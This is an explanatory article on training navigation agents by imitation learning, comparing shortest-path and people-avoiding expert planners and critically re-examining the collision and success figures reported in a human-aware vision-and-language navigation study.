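# Optimal and sub-optimal expert demonstrations for navigation agents: reaching goals and avoiding collisions with people

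## What is an expert demonstration, and when is an expert "sub-optimal"?

A navigation agent is a program that steers a robot, or a simulated body, through a building or along a street to a goal. Engineers often build such agents by imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy examples from a navigator that already does the task well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls the source of the examples the expert, which can be a person or an algorithm. The network is the student. Other papers may call the expert the teacher, the oracle or the demonstrator.

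Where people share the space, the designer can have the expert take the shortest route and ignore anyone standing on it, or have it detour, wait or slow down to keep clear. *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two experts for agents that follow plain-language instructions in homes, calling the shortest-path expert "optimal" and the cautious one "sub-optimal". These labels rank the experts only by how directly and reliably they reach the goal. They don't measure how often an agent trained on either expert's demonstrations reaches the goal or runs into someone on the way.

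### What the student copies

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a task in which a robot enters an unfamiliar building with an instruction such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". At each step, the robot receives an observation, usually a camera image from its own viewpoint, and picks an action from a short list. Li and colleagues allow six actions (move forward, turn left, turn right, look up, look down, stop) and give the agent a 60-degree field of view. The policy is the rule that turns the instruction and the observations so far into a probability for each possible action. A demonstration records one trip by the expert, pairing the observation at each step with the action the expert took.

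Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats these pairs as labelled examples and adjusts the student until it predicts the expert's actions. The usual quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid h_t, I)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, $a_t^*$ is the expert's action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history of observations up to that step, and $I$ is the instruction. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

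The formula has no term for people or for the goal. If the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1, the penalty is the same whether the action it prefers would take it into an empty alcove or into a person. Under pure behaviour cloning, the student can learn how to behave around people only from the expert's choices. A low loss also does not guarantee good navigation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, notes that success when the student acts depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it gets into.

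*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The method aims to counter covariate shift, the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the student reaches by its own actions. Training usually begins with trips by the expert, as in behaviour cloning. The student then controls the agent, often badly, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there. These new pairs join the old ones, the student trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can keep control for a share of the steps, so that the data does not fill with states the student will never visit once it has improved.

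Unlike behaviour cloning, this requires the expert to choose an action in any state, including states it would never have entered itself, such as being half a metre from a person it would normally have avoided.

### Where experts come from

That demand favours path planners, algorithms that compute a route on a map, because they can do so from any point, as often as the training needs. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) classifies experts for problems such as scheduling and vehicle routing, and its reasoning also applies to navigation: human decisions can be inconsistent and are expensive to collect in quantity, whereas an algorithm can produce many consistent demonstrations.

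Planners also suit simulators, because the simulator already has the map. The planner can read the positions of the walls, the goal and every person, including people behind a closed door. Researchers call this privileged information, which the expert can use but the student cannot observe. A robot in an unfamiliar home has no such map, so researchers train a student instead of installing the planner. The imitation gap is the performance the student loses because it cannot see what the expert's actions depended on.

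The simplest kind of planner finds the shortest path. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a study of navigation by a four-legged robot, the expert runs A\*, a classic search algorithm, over a grid of 20-centimetre cells. If the grid contains a route to the goal, A\* finds a shortest one. Planners that sample routes at random lack that guarantee in finite time, and their demonstrations vary between runs. The student in that study learns from about ten million expert steps, far more than people could practically collect by driving the robot by hand.

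A planner that avoids people can use the same search on an altered map. Li and colleagues' cautious expert removes the places that people affect from the map and runs A\* on the rest.

An exploring planner has to search before it can plan a full route. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) wanted students that find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible within a fixed number of steps. One of their experts uses the rooms observed so far and statistics on which kinds of room tend to contain which objects. It has no access to the contents of rooms it has not entered, so its demonstrations include decisions about where to look.

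The expert can also be a trained policy. *TAME-Nav* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which one network learns by trial and error with privileged information and a second network then learns from the first, using only the observations a real robot would have.

Finally, the expert can be a person. In *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018) drove a remote-controlled car around a university campus at walking pace and trained it on the recordings. They chose imitation partly because pedestrians follow subtle social norms that are hard to quantify. They also found the original DAgger unsuitable because it would have let a partly trained car make mistakes among pedestrians.

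### How to score arrival and collisions

Four measures recur in this literature. An episode is one attempt at one route. For episode $i$ of $N$, let $d_i$ be the distance in metres between the agent's stopping point and the goal, and let $c_i$ be the number of collisions.

| Measure | In words | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation error (NE) | average distance from the goal at the end | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i$ |
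| Success rate (SR) | share of episodes that end close enough to the goal, typically within 3 m | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(d_i \le 3)$ |
| Total collision rate (TCR) | average number of collisions per episode | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$ |
| Collision rate (CR) | share of episodes with at least one collision | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min(c_i, 1)$ |

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

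Suppose an agent makes four trips. It stops 1, 2, 2 and 9 metres from the goal, and it collides 0, 3, 0 and 1 times. Its navigation error is 3.5 m, its success rate 75%, its total collision rate 1.0 and its collision rate 50%. The fourth trip accounts for most of the navigation error, and the second for most of the total collision rate. Despite its name, the total collision rate is the average number of collisions per trip, so it can exceed 1.

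Papers can define the same metric differently. Wang and colleagues define success by distance alone. Li and colleagues describe a successful trip as one that ends within range of the goal and has no collisions, although their printed formula tests only for collisions. On the four trips above, requiring both arrival and no collisions would cut the success rate from 75% to 50%. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also requires both arrival and obstacle avoidance.

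The definition of "collision" also varies. Li and colleagues count a collision whenever the agent comes within 1 m of a person, even without contact. Dong and colleagues use a 3 m threshold when the agent moves between fixed viewpoints. When it moves continuously, they count a collision if the space around the agent overlaps the space around a person.

A success rate based on distance alone can stay the same when safety changes. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, added a collision guard to navigation agents in a simulator that lets an agent slide along whatever it hits. The success rate did not change, but the share of collision-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

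### Optimal for which objective?

A planner is optimal only with respect to the cost it minimises. Take a goal with two routes to it. The direct route is 8 m long and passes within 1 m of a person, which counts as one collision under the rule of Li and colleagues. The other route is 14 m long and keeps clear the whole way. Let the expert minimise

$$\text{cost} = \text{length} + \lambda \times \text{collisions}$$

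$\lambda$ is the number of extra metres the designer will accept to avoid one collision. The short route has a cost of $8 + \lambda$ and the long route has a cost of 14, so they tie at $\lambda = 6$. The short route is optimal below 6, and the long route is optimal above it. For example, the short and long routes have costs of 10 and 14 when $\lambda = 2$, and 28 and 14 when $\lambda = 20$.

A shortest-path expert behaves as if $\lambda$ were zero, while an expert that removes occupied places from the map chooses routes as if $\lambda$ were infinite. Each is optimal for its own cost and sub-optimal for the other's, and no calculation can determine which value of $\lambda$ is right. Even careful designers can be expected to disagree. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (Möller, Furnari and colleagues, 2021) notes that people react differently to robots, which makes it hard to settle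 on one "correct" way of moving around them.

Without the detour, the only way to the goal is an 8 m corridor with a person standing in it. The shortest-path expert goes through the corridor, reaches the goal, and records one collision. A planner that has removed the corridor from its map has no route. It can wait, but it fails if the person stays there until the episode runs out of steps. If it halts after 3 m, its navigation error is 5 m, and it records no success and no collision.

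The cost formula above doesn't work for this case because it has no penalty for failing to reach the goal, so never setting out would have the lowest cost. With a penalty $\mu$ for not reaching the goal, halting costs $3 + \mu$ and going through costs $8 + \lambda$, so halting is better only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu - 5$. If the designer sets $\mu$ at 50, the expert should halt only if a collision adds more to the cost than 45 m of walking.

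An expert's failed trips affect training as well as scoring. In behaviour cloning, the student learns to predict every action the expert took, including a "stop" 5 m short of the goal, unless someone removes the failed trips from the data.

### Three meanings of "sub-optimal"

An expert has an objective, some skill in pursuing it, and some information. Authors call an expert "sub-optimal" when any of these differs from the ideal, and they do not always say which.

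When an expert is cautious by design, caution is part of its objective. The expert that takes the 14 m route does what its designer wanted, and it looks sub-optimal only when judged by route length. The cautious expert of Li and colleagues is an example, though their description of it is inconsistent. They also call its guidance a weak signal that reflects imperfect real-world demonstrations, which suggests that the detours are mistakes.

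An expert can also be sub-optimal by its own objective, because of noise or lack of skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses six demonstrators whose expertise ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and in a harder test from 0.05 to 0.15. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately makes its experts mediocre by stopping their training at a chosen score below what they could have reached. Planners can fall short too, for example when a time limit forces a solver to return the best answer it has found so far.

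An agent that faithfully copies such an expert also copies its errors, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn, and researchers have developed methods that correct for poor demonstrations or reduce their influence. These methods could do harm if applied to a cautious expert. A filter that scored demonstrations by route length would discard the 14 m detour, the behaviour the designer wanted to teach.

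Finally, an expert can be sub-optimal because it has limited information. Meher and colleagues also built an expert that knows the location of every target from the start. It collects more targets than the expert that must search room by room. The searching expert is therefore sub-optimal when judged by its own results, but it produced the better student.

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example of the reverse problem, where the expert's behaviour is optimal for the expert but the student cannot copy it. In a small grid world, the expert observes all eight cells around it, so its fastest policy is to move straight to the goal without turning. The student observes only the three cells in front of it and must keep turning to avoid walking into obstacles.

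Gawas and colleagues classify experts by information and skill separately. An expert can have perfect foresight but rely on a rough heuristic, or ignore the future but solve its narrower problem exactly. Their classification has no category for differences in objective, such as caution. Li and colleagues' cautious expert has ample information, since it plans over a map of the whole building and knows where people are, even when the student's 60-degree camera may not have them in view.

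## How do the two experts behave when they navigate themselves?

Li and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 study mostly concerns trained agents, but in an appendix they had the two experts navigate the simulator themselves. They measured how often each expert reached its goal and how often it came too close to a person on the way.

### The buildings, the people and the routes

The simulator uses Matterport3D, a collection of photographic 3D scans of 90 real buildings. An agent can stand only at one of 10,567 fixed viewpoints, and it moves by jumping to a neighbouring one. The viewpoints and the links between them form a graph, and a route is a chain of linked viewpoints.

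Li and colleagues placed 374 animated people in these buildings, about four in each. They used the language model GPT-4 to generate activities for 29 kinds of room, such as talking on the phone while pacing a hallway. Fifty survey participants helped to pick 145 of these activities, and a motion-generating model turned each into three 7.5-second animations (120 frames at 16 frames a second). About 49% of the people stay within a metre of where they started, and the average person covers 2.85 m. People pass through about 8% of the viewpoints and are visible from 46%. Coming within 1 m of a person counts as a collision.

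Dong and colleagues, who later rebuilt the simulator, found that more than half of the 2024 animations did not accurately match their written descriptions. They also criticise the older simulator for treating people as static obstacles. The mismatched animations matter more for a student, which has to recognise people through a camera, than for a planner that reads their positions directly. The lack of movement probably helps the cautious expert, because a map of people's positions stays correct for longer.

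The routes come from Room-to-Room, an earlier dataset without people that *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) explains that the dataset's makers picked pairs of viewpoints, computed the shortest path between them, and asked workers to describe the path in words. This gave 7,189 routes and 21,567 instructions, three per route. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the instructions to mention the people, which raised the average length from 29 words to 69. For example, the instruction for a route down some steps gained a warning not to disturb a couple talking on the balcony.

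Room-to-Room has two validation sets. The "seen" set has 1,020 instructions in the 61 buildings used for training, and the "unseen" set has 2,349 instructions in 11 new buildings. Students may do worse in unfamiliar buildings, but a planner has the full map in both cases, so any difference in its scores comes from the building layouts and where people are.

### The cautious expert, step by step

Room-to-Room's routes are already shortest paths, so the shortest-path expert can follow the reference route to its end. It arrives every time because of how the routes were chosen.

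The cautious expert repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal:

1. It removes from the graph every viewpoint that people affect within some radius $r$. If the full graph is $G = (N, E)$, with viewpoints $N$ and links $E$, and $N_h$ is the set of affected viewpoints, the remaining graph is $G' = (N \setminus N_h, E')$.
2. It runs A\* on $G'$ to find the shortest remaining route.
3. If there is a person on the planned route, perhaps because they have just walked onto it, the expert tries a local adjustment. It picks the cheapest next position that the person does not occupy.
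4. If no local adjustment is possible, it reroutes, provided the person is closer than a threshold distance $\delta$.
5. It records a collision if the person is closer than a minimum safe distance $\epsilon$, and then makes its move.

If someone is on the phone at a viewpoint on the direct route from a hall to a kitchen, the cautious expert deletes that viewpoint and plans a longer route through the dining room. If a second person then steps in front of the expert, it moves to a free viewpoint beside that person or, if there is none, looks for another route.

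This expert can still collide with people, because step 5 records that a person is too close but does not stop the move. Someone may also be standing beside the starting point, before the expert has had a chance to avoid them.

The algorithm has no step for waiting, although Li and colleagues describe waiting for people to move as one way an agent should adapt. It also doesn't specify what the expert does when step 2 finds no route, which will happen whenever someone affects the goal's viewpoint, because deleting that viewpoint deletes the goal. Li and colleagues count 1,041 activities at the end of a route. If each belongs to a different instruction, about 5% of instructions end near a person, which could account for roughly half of the cautious expert's failures.

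A larger radius $r$ would keep the expert further from people but close off more routes. The published comparison covers only one version of the cautious expert, so it gives a single point on this trade-off.

### Collisions at critical nodes

Some collisions are hard to blame on the agent. If a person stands in the only corridor to the goal, an agent can't reach the goal without passing them. Li and colleagues try to identify such places, which they call critical nodes, and exclude collisions there from their scores.

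Their test compares each node on the route with the one after it. Call the two nodes $v$ and $w$, and let $S(v)$ and $S(w)$ stand for the sets of nodes reachable from each. Then $v$ is critical when the two sets do not overlap:

$$S(v) \cap S(w) = \emptyset$$

"Reachable" must mean reachable in one jump here, so a node is critical if it and the next node have no neighbour in common. On a looser reading no node would be critical, because an agent in a connected building can eventually get from any node to any other.

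In a corridor with four viewpoints in a row, A, B, C and D, the neighbours of B are A and C, and the neighbours of C are B and D. B and C have no neighbours in common, so B is critical. In an open room where viewpoints P, Q and R all link to one another, P and Q share the neighbour R, so P is not critical on a route from P to Q.

The test uses only immediate neighbours, so it can wrongly mark a viewpoint as critical or miss a critical one. B counts as critical even if a side door at A leads through another room to D. A doorway that is the only entrance to a room doesn't count if it links to two viewpoints inside the room that also link to each other, because it then shares a neighbour with whichever one comes next.

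Li and colleagues score a trip by subtracting the number of human activities at critical nodes from the number of collisions. A trip with three collisions and two such activities counts as having one collision. The adjustment substantially lowered one trained agent's collision rate in seen buildings, from 0.64 to 0.52. Their reasons for it are hard to reconcile, because they call critical nodes important for a realistic evaluation but also argue that it is fairer to exclude them.

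The exclusion also favors the shortest-path expert. If someone blocks the only way to the goal at a critical node, the scoring ignores that expert's collision but still counts the cautious expert's failure to arrive. The cautious expert is therefore penalized for stopping and gets no credit for avoiding a collision.

### What fewer collisions cost

Li and colleagues report these results for the two experts:

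| Expert | Buildings | NE (m) | SR | TCR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path | seen | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Cautious | seen | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shortest-path | unseen | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Cautious | unseen | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The shortest-path expert has a perfect success rate despite its collisions, so success here cannot require a collision-free trip, whatever the written definition.

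When the cautious expert fails, it probably ends far from the goal. If its successful trips end exactly at the goal, as a planner's normally would, its failed trips end about 6 m away on average in seen buildings (0.67 ÷ 0.11) and about 7 m away in unseen ones.

Success rate and total collision rate are both calculated per trip, so they can be compared directly. Per 100 trips in seen buildings, the cautious expert has 11 fewer arrivals and 10 fewer collisions. In unseen buildings, it has 9 fewer arrivals and 8 fewer collisions. In both cases, it loses about 1.1 arrivals for each collision it avoids. These are averages, and some detours may well have avoided a collision without preventing an arrival.

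The cost formula from the previous section adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for a collision and $\mu$ for not reaching the goal. Leaving route length aside, the cautious expert is better if $\lambda$ is greater than about $1.1\mu$. For example, if the penalty for not reaching the goal equals 50 m of walking, the penalty for a collision has to be more than about 55 m. A collision here can be as mild as passing 90 cm from someone sitting at a table. The designer of a heavy robot for a care home might set the collision penalty that high, while the designer of a small office robot might not.

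The collision rates suggest a better bargain. In seen buildings the rate falls by 18 percentage points, from 0.22 to 0.04, for 11 points of success. But the two percentages are not shares of the same total. If $K$ trips still have a collision after the adjustment for critical nodes, the collision rate is in effect

$$CR = \frac{K}{\beta L}$$

where $L$ is the number of trips and $\beta$ is the share of instructions that people affect. Success rate divides by $L$ alone. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a collision rate of 0.22 would mean 11 trips with a collision out of 100, not 22.

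The table doesn't give $\beta$, but it does imply an upper limit. The number of trips with a collision can't exceed the number of collisions, so $\beta \times CR \le TCR$. For the shortest-path expert, this makes $\beta$ at most about 0.64 in seen buildings (0.14 ÷ 0.22) and 0.5 in unseen ones (0.09 ÷ 0.18). The 18-point fall in CR in seen buildings therefore represents at most about 11.5 trips in 100, and the 17-point fall in unseen buildings at most about 8.5. By this measure, the cautious expert still gives up about one arrival for each trip it keeps free of collisions.

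Li and colleagues also express the difference in unseen buildings as a percentage: the shortest-path expert's collision rate is 1,700% higher than the cautious expert's. That figure, (0.18 − 0.01) ÷ 0.01, depends heavily on the 0.01, which is rounded to one significant digit. The true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so even if 0.18 is exact, the increase could be anywhere from 1,100% to 3,500%.

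That 0.01 comes from very few trips. If the unseen set still has 2,349 instructions and people affect half of them, it is about 12 instructions, or four routes with three instructions each. The difference of 17 percentage points is much steadier, since rounding can change it by at most one point.

### A second table with different figures

In the main text, Li and colleagues report the cautious expert's results again, under the name "Oracle", as a yardstick for trained agents. Some of the figures differ from those in the appendix:

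| Measure | Seen, appendix | Seen, main text | Unseen, appendix | Unseen, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NE (m) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SR | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TCR | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| CR | 0.04 | 0.175 | 0.01 | 0.037 |

The navigation errors and success rates appear to be swapped between seen and unseen buildings, but the total collision rates are not, so a mislabelled column cannot fully explain the results.

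The paper has a similar slip in its results for a trained agent called Airbert, which has a navigation error of 4.01 m and a success rate of 62% in buildings without people. One table lists this result under seen buildings and another under unseen ones. Dong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list it under unseen. That doesn't settle which of the two expert tables is right, but in both, caution reduces arrivals by a similar amount per avoided collision. With the main text's success rates, the cautious expert reaches the goal 0.9 fewer times per avoided collision in seen buildings and 1.4 fewer times in unseen ones.

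The disagreement over collision rate matters more. If the main text is correct, the increase is about 390% rather than 1,700%. In seen buildings, the cautious expert's collision rate would then be 0.175, only a fifth lower than the shortest-path expert's 0.22.

One possible explanation is that the appendix divides the cautious expert's colliding trips by all trips, while the main text divides them by only the trips that people affect. This would fit the appendix figures, where the cautious expert's CR equals its TCR in both sets of buildings. The two are equal if every colliding trip has exactly one collision and the divisor is all trips. Based on the main text's figures, $\beta$ would then be about 0.22 or 0.23.

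The shortest-path expert's collision rate can't have been calculated that way, because 0.22 is larger than its total collision rate of 0.14. If this explanation is right, the appendix compares two collision rates that are on different scales. With $\beta$ at 0.23, the shortest-path expert would collide on about 5 trips in 100 in seen buildings, nearly three times on each. The cautious expert would collide on about 4, once on each, so caution would mostly prevent repeated collisions on the same trip.

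That explanation is a guess, and a copying error could also have caused the mismatch. The total collision rate is safer for comparing these experts because the two tables agree on it, apart from rounding.

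## Did agents trained on the cautious expert collide less?

Li and colleagues report one student trained on each expert. The student of the cautious expert collided slightly more often in buildings from the training set and slightly less often in new ones:

| Student trained on | Buildings | NE (m) | SR | TCR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path expert | seen | 3.61 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
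| Cautious expert | seen | 3.98 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Shortest-path expert | unseen | 5.43 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Cautious expert | unseen | 5.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

In seen buildings, the agent trained on the cautious expert has 3 more collisions per 100 trips than the other agent and reaches the goal 3 fewer times. It is worse on all four measures there, so it is the worse agent for any positive penalties on collisions and missed goals. In unseen buildings, it has 2 fewer collisions per 100 trips but reaches the goal one fewer time. If each collision has a penalty of $\lambda$ and each missed goal a penalty of $\mu$, it is the better agent in unseen buildings when $\lambda > \mu/2$.

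The cautious expert itself lost more, about 1.1 arrivals for each collision avoided. But the figures are given to only two decimal places, so the true differences could be anywhere from 0 to 2 arrivals and from 1 to 3 collisions per 100 trips. The number of arrivals lost for each collision avoided could therefore be anywhere from zero to two.

The rises in collision rate (CR) and total collision rate in seen buildings are about the same size, although the 11-point rise in CR looks more serious. By the same limit as for the experts, $\beta$, the share of trips that people affect, is at most about 0.29 in the seen buildings (0.18 ÷ 0.63) and 0.36 in the unseen ones (0.24 ÷ 0.67). The 11-point rise is therefore at most about 3 trips in 100, and the 2-point fall in unseen buildings is less than 1 trip in 100.

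### Little of the experts' caution reached the students

The experts themselves differed far more than their students did. This table subtracts the shortest-path figure from the cautious one in each case:

| Measure | Buildings | Difference between experts | Difference between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | seen | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| SR | unseen | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| TCR | seen | −0.10 | +0.03 |
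| TCR | unseen | −0.08 | −0.02 |

In seen buildings, the agent trained on the cautious expert had 3 more collisions per 100 trips than the agent trained on the other expert. It would have had about 10 fewer if the agents had learned the whole difference between their experts. In unseen buildings it collided less than the other agent, by about a quarter of the difference between the experts.

Both students also collide more often than the shortest-path expert, which has 14 collisions per 100 trips in seen buildings and 9 in unseen ones. The cautious expert's student has 18 and 24. Both students collide more in unseen buildings than in seen ones, but the unseen routes don't seem to be more crowded, because the shortest-path expert collides less on them.

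In the same simulator, the choice of action space affected collisions more than the choice of expert did. Li and colleagues compared an agent that turns and steps with a 60-degree view against one with a panoramic action space, which lets the agent look all around and pick any neighbouring viewpoint directly. In seen buildings, the panoramic agent had a total collision rate of 0.24, against 0.69 for the other agent, and a success rate of 0.34, against 0.20. In unseen buildings, its collision rate was 0.25, against 0.54, and its success rate was 0.23, against 0.16. Changing the expert moved the total collision rate by at most 0.03.

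### Did cautious supervision make the student safer or more robust?

Li and colleagues concede that the cautious expert's guidance is slightly inferior, but they argue that it provides more realistic scenarios. In an appendix, they add that agents trained on its demonstrations can learn to navigate effectively and safely among people. When they discuss the two students, they report the changes in navigation error and success rate in seen buildings but not the changes in collisions, which are +20% for TCR and +21.2% for CR in their table.

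The agent trained on the cautious expert collides more than the other agent in seen buildings and only slightly less in unseen ones, which is not what we would expect if cautious demonstrations taught safety. It is more robust, in the sense that its performance drops less between seen and unseen buildings. Its total collision rate rises by 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the other agent. Its collision rate rises by 4 points, compared with 17, and its navigation error by 1.26 m, compared with 1.82 m.

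The smaller rise doesn't help the people in the building much, though. The cautious expert's student has a smaller rise mainly because its collision rate is higher to begin with. In new buildings, the two students' rates differ by 2 collisions per 100 trips. Measured by the rise alone, an agent that collided equally often everywhere would count as perfectly robust, however often it collided.

### Could the differences be chance?

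Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Neural networks trained twice on the same data usually differ somewhat, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. With one student per expert, readers cannot separate the effect of the expert from this variation.

The number of test trips gives a rough estimate of another source of chance variation, the choice of test instructions. If the test sets still contain 1,020 seen and 2,349 unseen instructions, as in Room-to-Room, and every trip is independent, the 95% margin on the difference in success rate is about 4 points in seen buildings and 3 points in unseen ones. The observed differences of 3 points and 1 point are both within these margins.

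Only the difference in seen collision rate might be larger than chance. If people affect 29% of the 1,020 instructions, the rate is based on about 296 trips, and the margin is about 8 points, smaller than the observed difference of 11. However, the three trips along each route pass the same people and are likely to end in similar ways. If all three always had the same outcome, there would be only about 99 independent trips, and the margin would grow to about 14 points. The true margin is probably between 8 and 14 points, so the 11-point difference could still be due to chance.

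Both students take the same test, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise than these margins suggest. But variation between training runs makes it less precise, and nobody has measured that variation for these students. So the evidence doesn't establish that cautious demonstrations made the student more dangerous in familiar buildings, either.

### Which student do the figures belong to?

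A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues report inconsistent results for what should be a single agent in different parts of their study.

The student in the expert comparison seems to be Airbert, one of four existing navigation agents that Li and colleagues retrained in their simulator with the cautious expert and a panoramic action space. Retrained Airbert has the same navigation error, success rate and total collision rate as the cautious expert's student in both sets of buildings, and six matching figures are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the student is Airbert, the expert comparison used the easier panoramic actions, not the 60-degree view that the benchmark is meant to require.

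Only the collision rates differ. Airbert also appears in the test of critical nodes, the places where Li and colleagues think a collision is hard to avoid. There, too, the cautious expert trained it. After rounding, its collision figures with critical nodes excluded are the same as those of the *shortest-path* expert's student:

| Where the result appears | Expert named | TCR, seen | CR, seen | TCR, unseen | CR, unseen |
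|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | cautious | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Retrained Airbert | cautious | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Airbert, critical nodes excluded | cautious | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Expert comparison | shortest-path | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

Li and colleagues state that they exclude critical nodes throughout their experiments, so the first three rows should be identical.

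A recalculation of $\beta$ between one table and the other may explain the mismatch between the first two rows. A smaller $\beta$ raises every collision rate by the same proportion and leaves the other measures unchanged. The retrained Airbert's collision rate is about 8% higher in seen buildings and 10% higher in unseen ones. Speaker-Follower, another of the retrained agents, differs from the panoramic agent described earlier by nearly the same ratios. Its collision rates are 0.87 and 0.63, about 9% and 11% higher than the panoramic agent's 0.80 and 0.57, while the two agents' navigation errors, success rates and total collision rates are identical. Recalculating $\beta$ would not change the order of the two students, as long as both rows of the expert comparison use the same value.

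The match between the last two rows is harder to explain away. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The critical-node test used the other student.** Someone evaluated the Airbert trained on the shortest-path expert and described it wrongly. The expert comparison is then correct as printed.
- **The rows of the expert comparison are swapped.** The cautious expert's student would then have fewer collisions in seen buildings (0.15 against 0.18) and more in unseen ones (0.26 against 0.24). This requires a second mistake, because the results for retrained Airbert would have to name the wrong expert as well.
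- **Both rows describe students of the cautious expert.** They might be two training runs, or two saved versions of one run. The table would then measure how much such students vary, and there would be no evidence about the choice of expert at all.

Scoring alone can't explain the differences between the two rows. With critical nodes included, Airbert's seen collision rate is 0.64 and its total collision rate is about 0.19 or 0.20, close to the cautious row's 0.63 and 0.18. But the rows also differ in navigation error, by 0.37 m in seen buildings, and excluding collisions from the count doesn't change where an agent stops.

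The labels for seen and unseen buildings are unreliable too. In a comparison of buildings with and without people, Li and colleagues list a navigation error of 5.24 m and a success rate of 0.40 for seen buildings, and 3.98 m and 0.50 for unseen ones. These are the results that the expert comparison gives for the cautious expert's student, with the columns reversed. The expert comparison probably has the labels right, since an agent should do better in buildings it trained in. If that comparison has them wrong, the cautious student's small advantage was in the seen buildings and its disadvantage was in the new ones, where safety matters more for a robot that has to work in unfamiliar homes.

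None of these corrections would result in an agent trained on the cautious expert colliding less in both sets of buildings. The lack of a clear benefit is therefore more trustworthy than any of the individual differences, though it doesn't prove that the true effect is zero.

### What happens when the demonstrations are random?

Li and colleagues also varied the demonstrations much more drastically. They trained VLN-CM, their own recurrent network, on the cautious expert's demonstrations and replaced a growing share of them with random walks through the buildings.

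| Random-walk data | SR, seen | TCR, seen | CR, seen | SR, unseen | TCR, unseen | CR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.48 |

The student trained only on random walks almost never reaches its goal. It has nearly three times as many collisions per trip as the student trained only on the expert, but its collision rate is lower, at 0.62 against 0.73 in seen buildings and 0.48 against 0.62 in unseen ones.

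Both can be true because the collision rate (CR) counts a trip once, however many collisions it has. Suppose an agent makes ten trips past people and comes too close to someone once on six of them. It has 6 collisions and a CR of 0.6. A second agent wanders near its starting point and meets someone on only four of its ten trips, but comes too close five times on each of those four. It has 20 collisions and a CR of 0.4, so it would look better to anyone who compared only CR.

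The half-random student in unseen buildings fits this pattern. If $\beta$ stayed the same, each trip with a collision had about 3.8 times as many collisions as before (1.15 ÷ 0.45, compared with 0.42 ÷ 0.62). A random walk often doubles back, so a student that copied one might well stay near the same person, but the averages don't show whether this happened. A fall in CR is therefore weak evidence of safer behaviour unless TCR falls too and the agent still reaches its goals.

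The strangest result is in the 3% row, where replacing a very small share of the demonstrations doubled the total collision rate in both sets of buildings, while success rose by a point. Either a student's repeated collisions are extremely sensitive to its training data, or something else changed between the two runs. In both cases, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between single runs is weak evidence that an expert's caution affects collisions.

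The same experiment does show that demonstrations matter. VLN-CM's success rate in seen buildings fell from 0.19 to 0.03 without expert demonstrations in its training data. VLN-CM is a much weaker agent than Airbert, so the two results may not transfer between agents, but they suggest that an agent can learn much about reaching goals from its expert but little about avoiding people.

Li and colleagues trained one agent, VLN-DT, without an expert. It is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the events so far and the total reward still to come. They trained it on 10,000 random walks, which scored 5 points for stopping near the target and −5 for stopping elsewhere, 1 point for a step towards the target and −0.1 for any other step, and −2 for a collision. At test time, they set the desired total reward to 5, and the network picks actions that went with similar totals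 in training.

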